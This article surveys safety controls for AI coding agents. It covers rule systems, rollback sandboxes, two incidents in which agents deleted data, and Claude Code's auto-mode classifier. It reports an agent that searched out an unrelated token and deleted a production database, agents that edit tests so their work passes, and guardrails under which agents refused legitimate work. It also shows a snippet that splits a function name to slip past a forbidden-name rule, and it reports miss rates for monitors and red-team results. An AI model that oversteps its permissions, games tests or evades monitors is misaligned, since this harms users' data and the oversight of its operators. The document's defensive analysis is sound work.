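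Each condition is a Python function, which the developer usually writes. For action code, it examines the script's text once, before the script runs. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, checks every tool call with its actual arguments. A condition that looks for the `rm` command will miss a script that deletes a folder with Python's own functions. ShellSieve found such gaps in lists of forbidden commands.

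Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and tested them with 30 requests of each kind. The agent refused many requests but tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these (79%). In two categories, the agent wrote 58 scripts that did not contain the requested flaw, so the rules had nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of "over 90%". Most of the remaining misses involved side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

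When Wang, Poskitt and Sun inspected the 333 flagged scripts, they judged 58 (17%) harmless. That figure comes from requests for risky code, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. In their tests with a household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, and the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

AgentSpec adds very little delay. It takes about 1.4 milliseconds to load a rule and 2.8 milliseconds to check the conditions for a script, while an average run takes 25.4 seconds. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer.

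### Progent: permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows or forbids each tool call based on the tool's name and arguments, much as Claude Code's allow and deny rules do. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Progent can therefore attempt the task with Alice's list, which CaMeL cannot. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for her email. If the list says to post a summary on Slack, the model proposes a rule that allows Slack messages. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval, but if the new rules are only stricter, Progent applies them at once. A planted instruction to forward the inbox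 might fool the model into proposing a new permission, but Progent would not grant it without approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on completed tasks, even though Shi and colleagues set it to approve every rule change automatically. Only 6% of the changes would have needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each of those changes, no attack succeeded. In SecureClaw's later comparison, Progent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded.

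Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires, or one that changes only what the agent tells the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand.

### Rules applied during generation

CaMeL, AgentSpec and Progent use separate software to block forbidden actions that the agent's model proposes. Xu's rule-enforced generation would instead use prompts, training or constrained decoding to keep the model from writing forbidden code.

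Prompting takes the least effort and is usually the weakest method. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, marking outside text as untrusted reduced attack success from 57.7% to 41.7%, and repeating the user's request after each tool call reduced it to 27.8%. Training can achieve more. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 4.8% of attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with no other defence. Both methods make a violation less likely, but the model can still write the forbidden code.

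Willison argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. This is a good reason not to rely on prompts or training to stop prompt injection. The argument applies less to an agent's accidental mistakes, because nobody is searching for the ones that get through, so a prompt that prevents most of them is well worth having.

A perfect score on a benchmark does not show that a defence will stop every attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a sanitizer, a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack while the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks, far more than with CaMeL. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks succeeded, although the researchers attribute this to tests that count harmless actions as attacks. Because the sanitizer is a model, an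 attacker may still find instructions that it fails to remove.

Constrained decoding, which removes forbidden tokens from the model's options, does exclude the forbidden text. However, different code can have the same effect. If the rule forbids `os.remove`, Python's function for deleting a file, a script can build the name from two pieces:

```python
getattr(os, "re" + "move")(path)
```

A developer could close this gap by allowing calls only to a short list of functions, but the agent would then lose much of the flexibility of code. The developer also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, and companies that host models offer only limited forms of that control.

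| How the rule works | Can a violation still happen? |
|---|---|
| Prompt or training | Yes, but less often |
| Constrained decoding | The model cannot write the forbidden text, but other code may do the same thing |
| AgentSpec | Yes, if the conditions miss it or the user approves it |
| Progent | Not through a call the current rules forbid |
| CaMeL | No tool call outside the program can happen, but false data can affect the calls in it |

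The guarantees for Progent and CaMeL hold only if the agent cannot bypass the software that enforces them. For example, the version of Progent that needs no changes to the agent cannot control tools built into the agent.

### Who writes and maintains the rules

The main objection to all these systems is that, like LACUNA, they need people to write the rules. Piet and colleagues say policies take a lot of work to write and doubt that anyone can anticipate every situation. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds it hard to think through such policies, so ordinary users are unlikely to manage it.

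The benchmark has 25 categories with 30 risky requests each, and Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their 25 rules from its descriptions of the risks. They argue that rules can be reused because these 25 covered 750 requests, or 30 per rule. That ratio is little help in estimating how many rules a company would need for risks that nobody has sorted into categories.

AgentSpec also tested rules written by OpenAI's o1. Given 75 examples, o1 produced rules that caught 87.3% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Many of its rules were too narrow, such as one that protected the system files named in the examples but not similar files in the same folder. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids that stopped the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but they would still have to guess at anything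 the developer left vague.

*AgentGuard*, from September 2026, instead derives 15 guardrails from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving. Each guardrail states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what the agent should do instead. In one simplified example, an agent that has to fix a bug changes the test that exposed it. The resulting guardrail requires the agent to fix the program and run the test again, unless the user asked for a change to the test.

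These guardrails are written instructions. The agent loads the relevant ones into its context before it acts. If the agent ignores them, nothing blocks the action. They are therefore a kind of prompt, even though they look like AgentSpec rules.

AgentGuard tested its guardrails on 100 new tasks, running Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each task three times with the guardrails and three times without. The guardrails reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%, and raised the share in which the agent did everything right from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the average run took 3.9% longer, and in 19.3% of the guarded runs the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work, which it never did without the guardrails.

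Every task included a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, so abnormal runs would be much rarer in ordinary use. All the tests used the same software project, and the reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrails. Even so, the reduction is too large to dismiss. AgentGuard still needs people, because reviewers had already identified what the agent did wrong in the 461 records. Recognising a mistake in a record is probably easier than predicting it, but a team has to experience or provoke the failures first.

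A developer could turn some of these guardrails into rules that separate software enforces. For example, AgentSpec could detect that an agent is about to edit a test file and ask the user to confirm. It is harder to write a condition that checks whether the user's original request called for that edit. The developer would have to make the rule ask the user every time or let a model judge the request.

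## Transactions and the PocketOS deletion: what rollback can undo

The rules in CaMeL, AgentSpec and Progent depend on someone deciding in advance what the agent may do. Rollback needs less foresight because the agent acts first, and if the result is bad, the user or the surrounding software restores a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint. This works well for files on one computer but can't undo changes the agent makes elsewhere. A small company named PocketOS found this out in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single web request.

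### Keep the change or restore the checkpoint

Yan's prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) treats each command an agent runs as a transaction, an idea borrowed from databases. In a transaction, either all the changes take effect or none do. For example, a bank transfer that fails between the withdrawal and the deposit must not lose the money.

The prototype first sorts each command into one of three classes. It immediately runs read-only commands, such as one that lists the files in a folder. It refuses commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Before running any other command that changes files, such as one that installs a package, it copies the project folder.

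When the command ends, the prototype looks at its exit code, a number that programs return to report how they finished. Zero conventionally means success. If the code is zero, the prototype keeps the changes and discards the copy. Otherwise it puts the copy back. Yan writes the rule as a formula, in which S(t) is the state before command C, and Δ(C) is the change the command makes:

```
S(t+1) = S(t) + Δ(C)    if C succeeds
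S(t+1) = S(t)           if C fails
```

The rule works well for a package installation that fails halfway. Without a checkpoint, the agent would be left with a broken mix of old and new packages that someone often has to clean up by hand.

Yan tested the prototype on a Python project of about 250 megabytes. Five scenarios used valid, safe commands, and five included syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. The prototype handled all 80 attempts correctly, 20 for each of four outcomes. It ran the read-only commands, blocked the destructive ones, restored the project after each failure and kept each valid change.

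These perfect scores are weak evidence of safety in real use. The blocked commands were all on the list, so the test could not reveal harmful commands missing from the list. Repeating ten scenarios also adds little if the software responds the same way each time. The agent's model had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Yan did not measure how much useful work the agent completed.

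The sandbox increased the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or by 39%, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. Most of the delay comes from copying the folder, so it depends on the size of the project and hardly on the size of the change. At the same speed, copying a 10-gigabyte project before a one-line edit would take more than a minute. Yan suggests that later versions use a file system that can take snapshots without copying everything.

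Yan argues that a delay of under two seconds is trivial compared with an agent bringing down the database behind a company's live service. The comparison is misleading because the prototype saves only local files, so restoring the project folder will not bring back a database that runs on another company's servers.

### Harm without an error

Suppose a pet shop asks an agent to change "cat" to "dog" in the text of its website. The agent runs a command that makes the replacement in every file, which also turns "category" into "dogegory" throughout the program. The command runs as written and returns zero, the exit code for success, so Yan's prototype keeps the damaged files and discards the only copy of the originals.

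Restoring on failure doesn't undo harmful commands that run without an error. Such commands are probably common, since most of the failed tasks in Xu's experiment ran without errors. The prototype's list of destructive commands might catch a few, but it has the same gaps as the lists that ShellSieve bypassed.

A command can also work properly and still return a non-zero exit code, as testing tools usually do when a test fails. The prototype would then restore the folder and remove any report the tool had written there. In Yan's published algorithm, the agent receives a notice that the state was rolled back instead of the command's output, which the agent needs to correct its code.

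A developer could instead keep each checkpoint until the end of the job and decide whether to roll back with better evidence, such as test results or a count of deleted files. But full copies soon take up a lot of space. Thirty copies of Yan's small project would fill 7.5 gigabytes.

### Changes in a separate layer

Copy-on-write avoids most of that copying. The original files stay where they are, and a separate layer stores only what the agent changes. Sandlock, the fast process sandbox for Linux, offers this as an option.

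Sandlock's supervisor redirects a command's file writes to the separate layer, but the command behaves as though it were changing the real project. When it reads a file, it gets the changed version if it has changed that file and the original otherwise. When it lists a folder, the supervisor combines the layer with the original files, so new files appear and deleted ones do not.

After the command ends, the developer can commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or keep the layer for inspection. A dry run shows the changes without applying them. In the pet shop example, the dry run would show edits to hundreds of program files when the owner had expected edits to a few pages of text. The owner could discard the layer and ask for a more careful replacement.

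Sandlock's default method sends each file operation through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng also provide BranchFS, a file system that avoids those round trips by storing the changes itself and can cap the size of the layer. Their published benchmarks do not include file-heavy work with either method, so the overhead that either would add to an ordinary software build is unknown.

Rollback restricts the agent very little inside its boundary. The agent can use any programming language and run any command, including one that deletes the whole project. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a script is safe. With copy-on-write, the harmless deletion script that LACUNA's compiler rejected could run, and the user could see which files it had deleted.

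The user still has to recognise a bad result. A person reviewing 300 changed files may miss one wrong number, much as people stop reading approval prompts. If the user edits a file while the agent is changing its own copy, someone has to merge the two versions. The longer the user waits to decide, the more good work a full rollback will discard along with the bad.

The larger difficulty is that Sandlock's layer captures file changes but not network requests. If the developer allows network access, rollback will not undo some effects. Blocking network access keeps everything reversible, but the agent can't install packages from the internet or use an outside service.

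### Undoing a web request

A second action can reverse some effects outside the sandbox. Yan gives the example of an agent that rents a server from Amazon and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files would leave the server running, so the sandbox should also send a request to shut it down. Database researchers call this a compensating action, and the undo functions in Cloudflare's Code Mode are an example.

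The idea has appeared in agent research since at least 2024, when Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed *GoEX*, a system for running model-generated actions. They suggested that people review the result of an action, which is often easier to judge than the code that produced it. The system would then need a way to undo the action or to limit the possible damage beforehand.

A compensating action rarely restores the earlier state completely. Amazon still charges for the minutes the server ran. Deleting a chat message removes it from the channel, but a colleague may already have read it. Sometimes no reverse action exists; for example, a service may let the agent delete a database but not restore it. The developer again has to anticipate every action the agent may take and know how to reverse it.

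The other approach is to delay the effect until someone has accepted the agent's work. Wang and Zheng propose extending Sandlock with a proxy that would hold outgoing web requests and release them when the developer commits the file changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, delaying the effects that can wait and compensating for the rest.

Delaying a request works well for an email, because the agent rarely needs anything back from the mail server, but it works badly when the next step depends on the reply. For example, an agent that rents a server needs the server's address before it can install anything there, and a delayed request doesn't return one.

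Restoring an earlier state can also cause new problems. An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a payment may pay again, and Wang and Zheng cite research showing that attackers can exploit rollback. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, warns in its documentation that restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, so a user who first restores one that is too old may lose a better one. Railway does keep the previous volume, so the user can still return to the data from before the restore.

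### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

The founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on April 29, after the company had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

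The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the service used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To make the request, it searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services.

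The agent then used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to call Railway's `volumeDelete` function on the volume that held the production database. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the sequence of events. The mistake about staging was honest, but searching for a token was overreach, much like Anthropic's example of the agent that hit a login error.

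Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not, and that every token therefore gave full control. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and project tokens could be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS had a token for its entire account. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear.

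The stored tokens Abdelwahab describes differ in which projects and environments they can access. Limiting the token in this way might not have prevented the deletion. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, PocketOS would still have needed a token with access to production. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, so Crane was right to ask for limits on individual operations.

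The accounts of the backups also differ, mainly because Crane wrote first. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. After the deletion, PocketOS could see no backups, and it restored a copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back but doesn't say which copy Railway used.

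The recovery came too late to prevent disruption that weekend. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were in the payment system but not in the old copy of the database, so PocketOS was still billing them even though it no longer had their accounts.

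### What could have prevented or repaired the loss

The table applies each of the main guardrails to the same events, assuming the agent could still read the token unless that guardrail prevented it.

| Guardrail | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Already in place, and did not stop it | Very little work |
| MicroVM with open network access | None | Start-up time and setup |
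| Blocking all requests to Railway | Would have prevented it | The agent could not manage staging on Railway either |
| Local checkpoint or copy-on-write layer | None | Disk space and some delay |
| Token limited to managing web addresses | Would have prevented it | Railway must offer such tokens, and users must choose them |
| Approval by a person, outside the agent's control | Would have prevented it if the person noticed the mistake | Unattended scripts have to wait |
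| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | Would have allowed a quick repair | Two more days of storage |
| Backup stored elsewhere | Repaired it, but only after the weekend's disruption | Storage, and possibly the loss of recent changes |

Crane had two sets of written rules in force, Cursor's own and the project's. The agent later quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asks. The deletion was a web request, not a Git command, but the agent's explanation treated the rule as covering both. Crane concludes that enforcement has to come from the services an agent uses, because text in a prompt is only advice. Instructions may still have prevented other mistakes that nobody noticed, but this failure shows that they are a poor last line of defence for a company's only database.

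A stronger boundary around the agent's computer would not have prevented the deletion by itself, because the agent could delete the database from inside a virtual machine with an ordinary web request and a valid token. Hiding the token would have helped more. Tracekit Box leaves out files that usually hold passwords, but its filter might have missed this token, which was in a file unrelated to the task. Cloudflare's isolates have no disk to search, but they cannot run the tools a coding agent needs.

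It would have been hard to block only the deletion by filtering web requests. Sandlock can allow or refuse a request based on its destination, path and method, such as GET for reading or POST for sending data. But Railway's interface uses GraphQL, which specifies the operation in the request's contents. The deletion was a POST to a general address, and a harmless request, such as one to change a site's web address, could be sent there the same way. To tell them apart, a filter would have to read the contents and recognize what Railway's functions do.

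An AgentSpec rule could have looked for `volumeDelete` in the command and asked the user for approval, but someone would have had to write the rule before the incident. A classifier that reviews destructive commands, like Claude Code's, could also have caught the command. LACUNA and CaMeL would have limited the agent to functions supplied by the developer, which probably wouldn't have included deleting a volume. But that limit would also have ruled out the open-ended troubleshooting that PocketOS wanted from a coding agent.

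Yan's sandbox would have copied the local project before running `curl`. Because the request succeeded, the sandbox would have discarded the copy and recorded the command as successful. A copy-on-write layer would have shown few or no file changes, which might have reassured a user who relied on its preview.

The simplest effective fix was to delay deletion. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, during which the user could undo the deletion. The API, the interface that agents and scripts use, had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to the API and applied it to backups too.

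Unlike holding requests in a proxy, this kind of delay lets Railway tell the agent immediately that it has accepted the request, while postponing the irreversible step. Existing scripts keep working, and nobody has to judge whether the agent meant well. The database would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored it within minutes. However, data that a customer wants deleted stays on Railway's servers for two more days, and a company that doesn't notice a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday can no longer recover the data.

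Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Typing "DELETE" would not be enough, because an agent can do that too. Approval could prevent the outage as well as the loss. However, companies also use the API for unattended jobs, which Railway would have to stop or exempt. An exemption would be hard to enforce when an agent uses the same kind of token as those jobs.

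Abdelwahab recommends giving agents Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of functions and leaves no token on the user's disk. This is a better way to connect an agent, but Abdelwahab overstates the protection by writing that with these functions "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The PocketOS agent found its own way to reach Railway, and an agent given the MCP server could still do the same if an old token remains in some file and the agent can send web requests.

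Railway's delay also covers only part of what an agent can destroy. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, described losing a company's bookings, customer data and financial records. A command inside the database caused the loss, and the post does not mention an agent. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. The accepted reply on Railway's forum explained that the volume was intact in this case, and that Railway could not reverse a single database command unless the customer had made backups.

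Postgres, the database involved, can undo even that command, but only until the transaction is committed. After that, the best protection is point-in-time recovery. The database writes every change to a log, and Railway can keep that log in separate storage. The customer can then restore the database to its state just before the bad command, whereas an ordinary backup restores only the last scheduled copy. In either case, the agent's credentials should not be able to delete the recovery data.

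### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats it as an allegation. Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one affected only the developer's own computer.

The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock option prices. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Claude Code had instructions to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It finished ten of eleven jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files.

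According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written the cleanup script itself. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which the agent had meant to delete roughly 7,300. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something.

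The agent had permission to clean up the test environment and seems to have made an honest mistake about where the files were. PocketOS lost its database to a single request that a filter might have recognised by name. In this case, each deletion was ordinary, and the error was in where the deletions happened and how many there were.

With copy-on-write, the script would have deleted the files only in the separate layer, and a preview would have shown more than seven times as many deletions as the agent intended. The developer could then have discarded the changes. Sandlock runs only on Linux, so this developer would have needed a Windows equivalent. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the test environment could also have stopped the script, provided it checked where each junction led.

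A checkpoint of the test environment alone might not have been enough, because the lost files were elsewhere. Yan's rule of restoring only after a failure would not have helped either if the script ended without an error, as it may well have. A rollback has to cover every place the code can write to, and links like these make it easy to miss one.

The developer used Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, but the script damaged that history too. Git's index, its list of file names, survived without the stored contents, so Git could still list thousands of files that it could no longer restore. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. Crane had made the same complaint about backups that disappear along with the volume they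 protect. Sending the Git history to another computer before starting the agent would have taken one command and perhaps a few minutes, although it would have saved only the files that the developer had added to Git.

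## Claude Code: permission prompts, a sandbox and a classifier combined

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the user had to approve each risky action. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox in which most commands could run without approval. In March 2026, it added auto mode, in which a model called a classifier allows or blocks actions instead of the user. All three guardrails are still in the product, and Anthropic has published figures on each.

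### Approval fatigue

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask before editing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge the risk. But within weeks, users paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts piled up, a problem known as approval fatigue.

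In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so someone who read every command would also approve nearly all of them, and these rates alone don't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. But people often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

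Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that started an interpreter such as Python or Node.js. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because an agent that can run any Python script can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

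Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but it gets harder as commands grow more complicated and people run several agents at once.

### The sandbox and its upkeep

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's process sandbox, which confines each shell command and any program the command starts. By default, a command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but Anthropic notes that it can read most of the computer. Network requests go through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and prompts the user about any new site.

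The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's login keys. Without the file limit, it could alter system files to regain network access.

The sandbox limits what commands can do, so Claude Code can run them without asking for permission. This reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but Anthropic gave no figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented.

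The sandbox works immediately on a Mac. On Linux, users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Users have to adapt the sandbox to their tools. Terraform, which manages servers, may need to write outside the project folder, in which case the user has to list the extra folders. Docker does not work in the sandbox, so the user has to let it run outside with the user's full access. A user who makes many such exceptions may end up with little protection.

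The default settings favour convenience. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If a package the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has told it to stop. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can propose running it outside, although users can disable this option. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's own file-editing tools or MCP servers.

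Anthropic describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance. Switching off permission prompts avoids this maintenance but provides no protection. Anthropic designed auto mode for people who want few interruptions and little setup.

### What auto mode allows without review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a preview for Team plan users. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

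Claude Code uses simple rules to approve as many actions as it can before it calls the classifier. It usually allows file reads and searches because they change nothing. It also allows commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows `npm test` to run a project's tests.

Claude Code allows edits to most files in the project folder because the user can review and undo them if the earlier work is in Git.

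The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It also checks the instructions when Claude hands part of a job to another agent.

If a user has allowed every command that starts with `python`, auto mode suspends that rule because it would let Claude run any Python script without review. Claude Code restores the rule when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can get more protection by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

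### How the classifier decides

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which a model outputs a single token to block or allow the action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If the filter blocks it, the same model receives the same material again, reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the model seldom uses time and tokens on reasoning.

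The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the files and web pages the agent reads, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds what looks like an attack.

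The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations or tool results, so if Claude tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether Claude looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of overreach. Another version, which received only the agent's actions and not the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

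The classifier's rules, written in ordinary English, require it to block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, or skip the review of changes to shared systems. It must also judge what an action will do, so if Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should examine the script.

The user can authorise many dangerous actions by describing them specifically. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Other rules, such as the one against leaking data, apply whatever the user says.

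Claude Code also has an option, Code Mode, in which Claude writes a program that calls several tools. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs, and Anthropic says it doesn't review the individual calls. This saves time in a program with a thousand calls, but the files or records the program will act on may not be clear when the classifier reviews it. Users can still write rules that block particular calls or require approval for them.

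### After the classifier blocks an action

Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. If the block was a mistake, Claude usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about further actions.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. When auto mode launched, Claude Code ended such a run at the same limits. It now blocks the action and lets Claude continue. This keeps a few mistaken blocks from ruining a long job, but it also lets a misbehaving agent continue where Claude Code would previously have stopped it.

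### False alarms and missed actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would block 850 out of 10,000 harmless calls, while the full classifier would block 40. But the full classifier missed about 9 of the 52 overreaching actions, compared with about 3 for the fast filter alone.

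In a long session where the classifier reviewed 500 harmless calls, the fast filter alone would block about 42, more than twice the limit of 20, while the full classifier would block two.

Most blocks could still be mistakes, because harmful actions are rare. If an agent made 10 harmful calls and 10,000 harmless ones, the full classifier would block about 8 of the harmful calls and 40 of the harmless ones at the measured rates. Five out of six blocks would then be wrong. Auto mode is usable because a wrong block normally requires only one retry.

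The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, and arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully.

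### A study of 1,053 testers

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked with a coding agent in an environment set up for the study, and they knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

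The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed every command that the classifier allowed, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Adding a review by an inattentive person would therefore cause many interruptions and improve safety very little.

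The testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue that Anthropic has published.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have wanted to finish quickly. A developer would probably notice a command aimed at a familiar production database. But a developer who had already approved thousands of harmless prompts might be less attentive than a tester who had seen 50.

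The test may also have favoured the classifier. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated job conflicts with the user's request, so a model that compares the two has a strong clue. Real overreach is often harder to detect because it looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier rejected, so the comparison covers only their failures to reject dangerous ones.

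Anthropic designed and paid for the study and sells the product, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason. The study gives good evidence that routine prompts are a weak guardrail when people have little reason to read them. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than a careful engineer who knows the system.

### Evidence from real sessions and hired attackers

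Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

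This study involved people doing their own work, unlike the tester study, but its comparison is weaker. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or kind of work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have a slightly higher overall rate of serious harm than manual approval. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

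Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks attacking the classifier under contract. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic never had access to. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were much more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the earlier 17% is still the figure to use for those mistakes.

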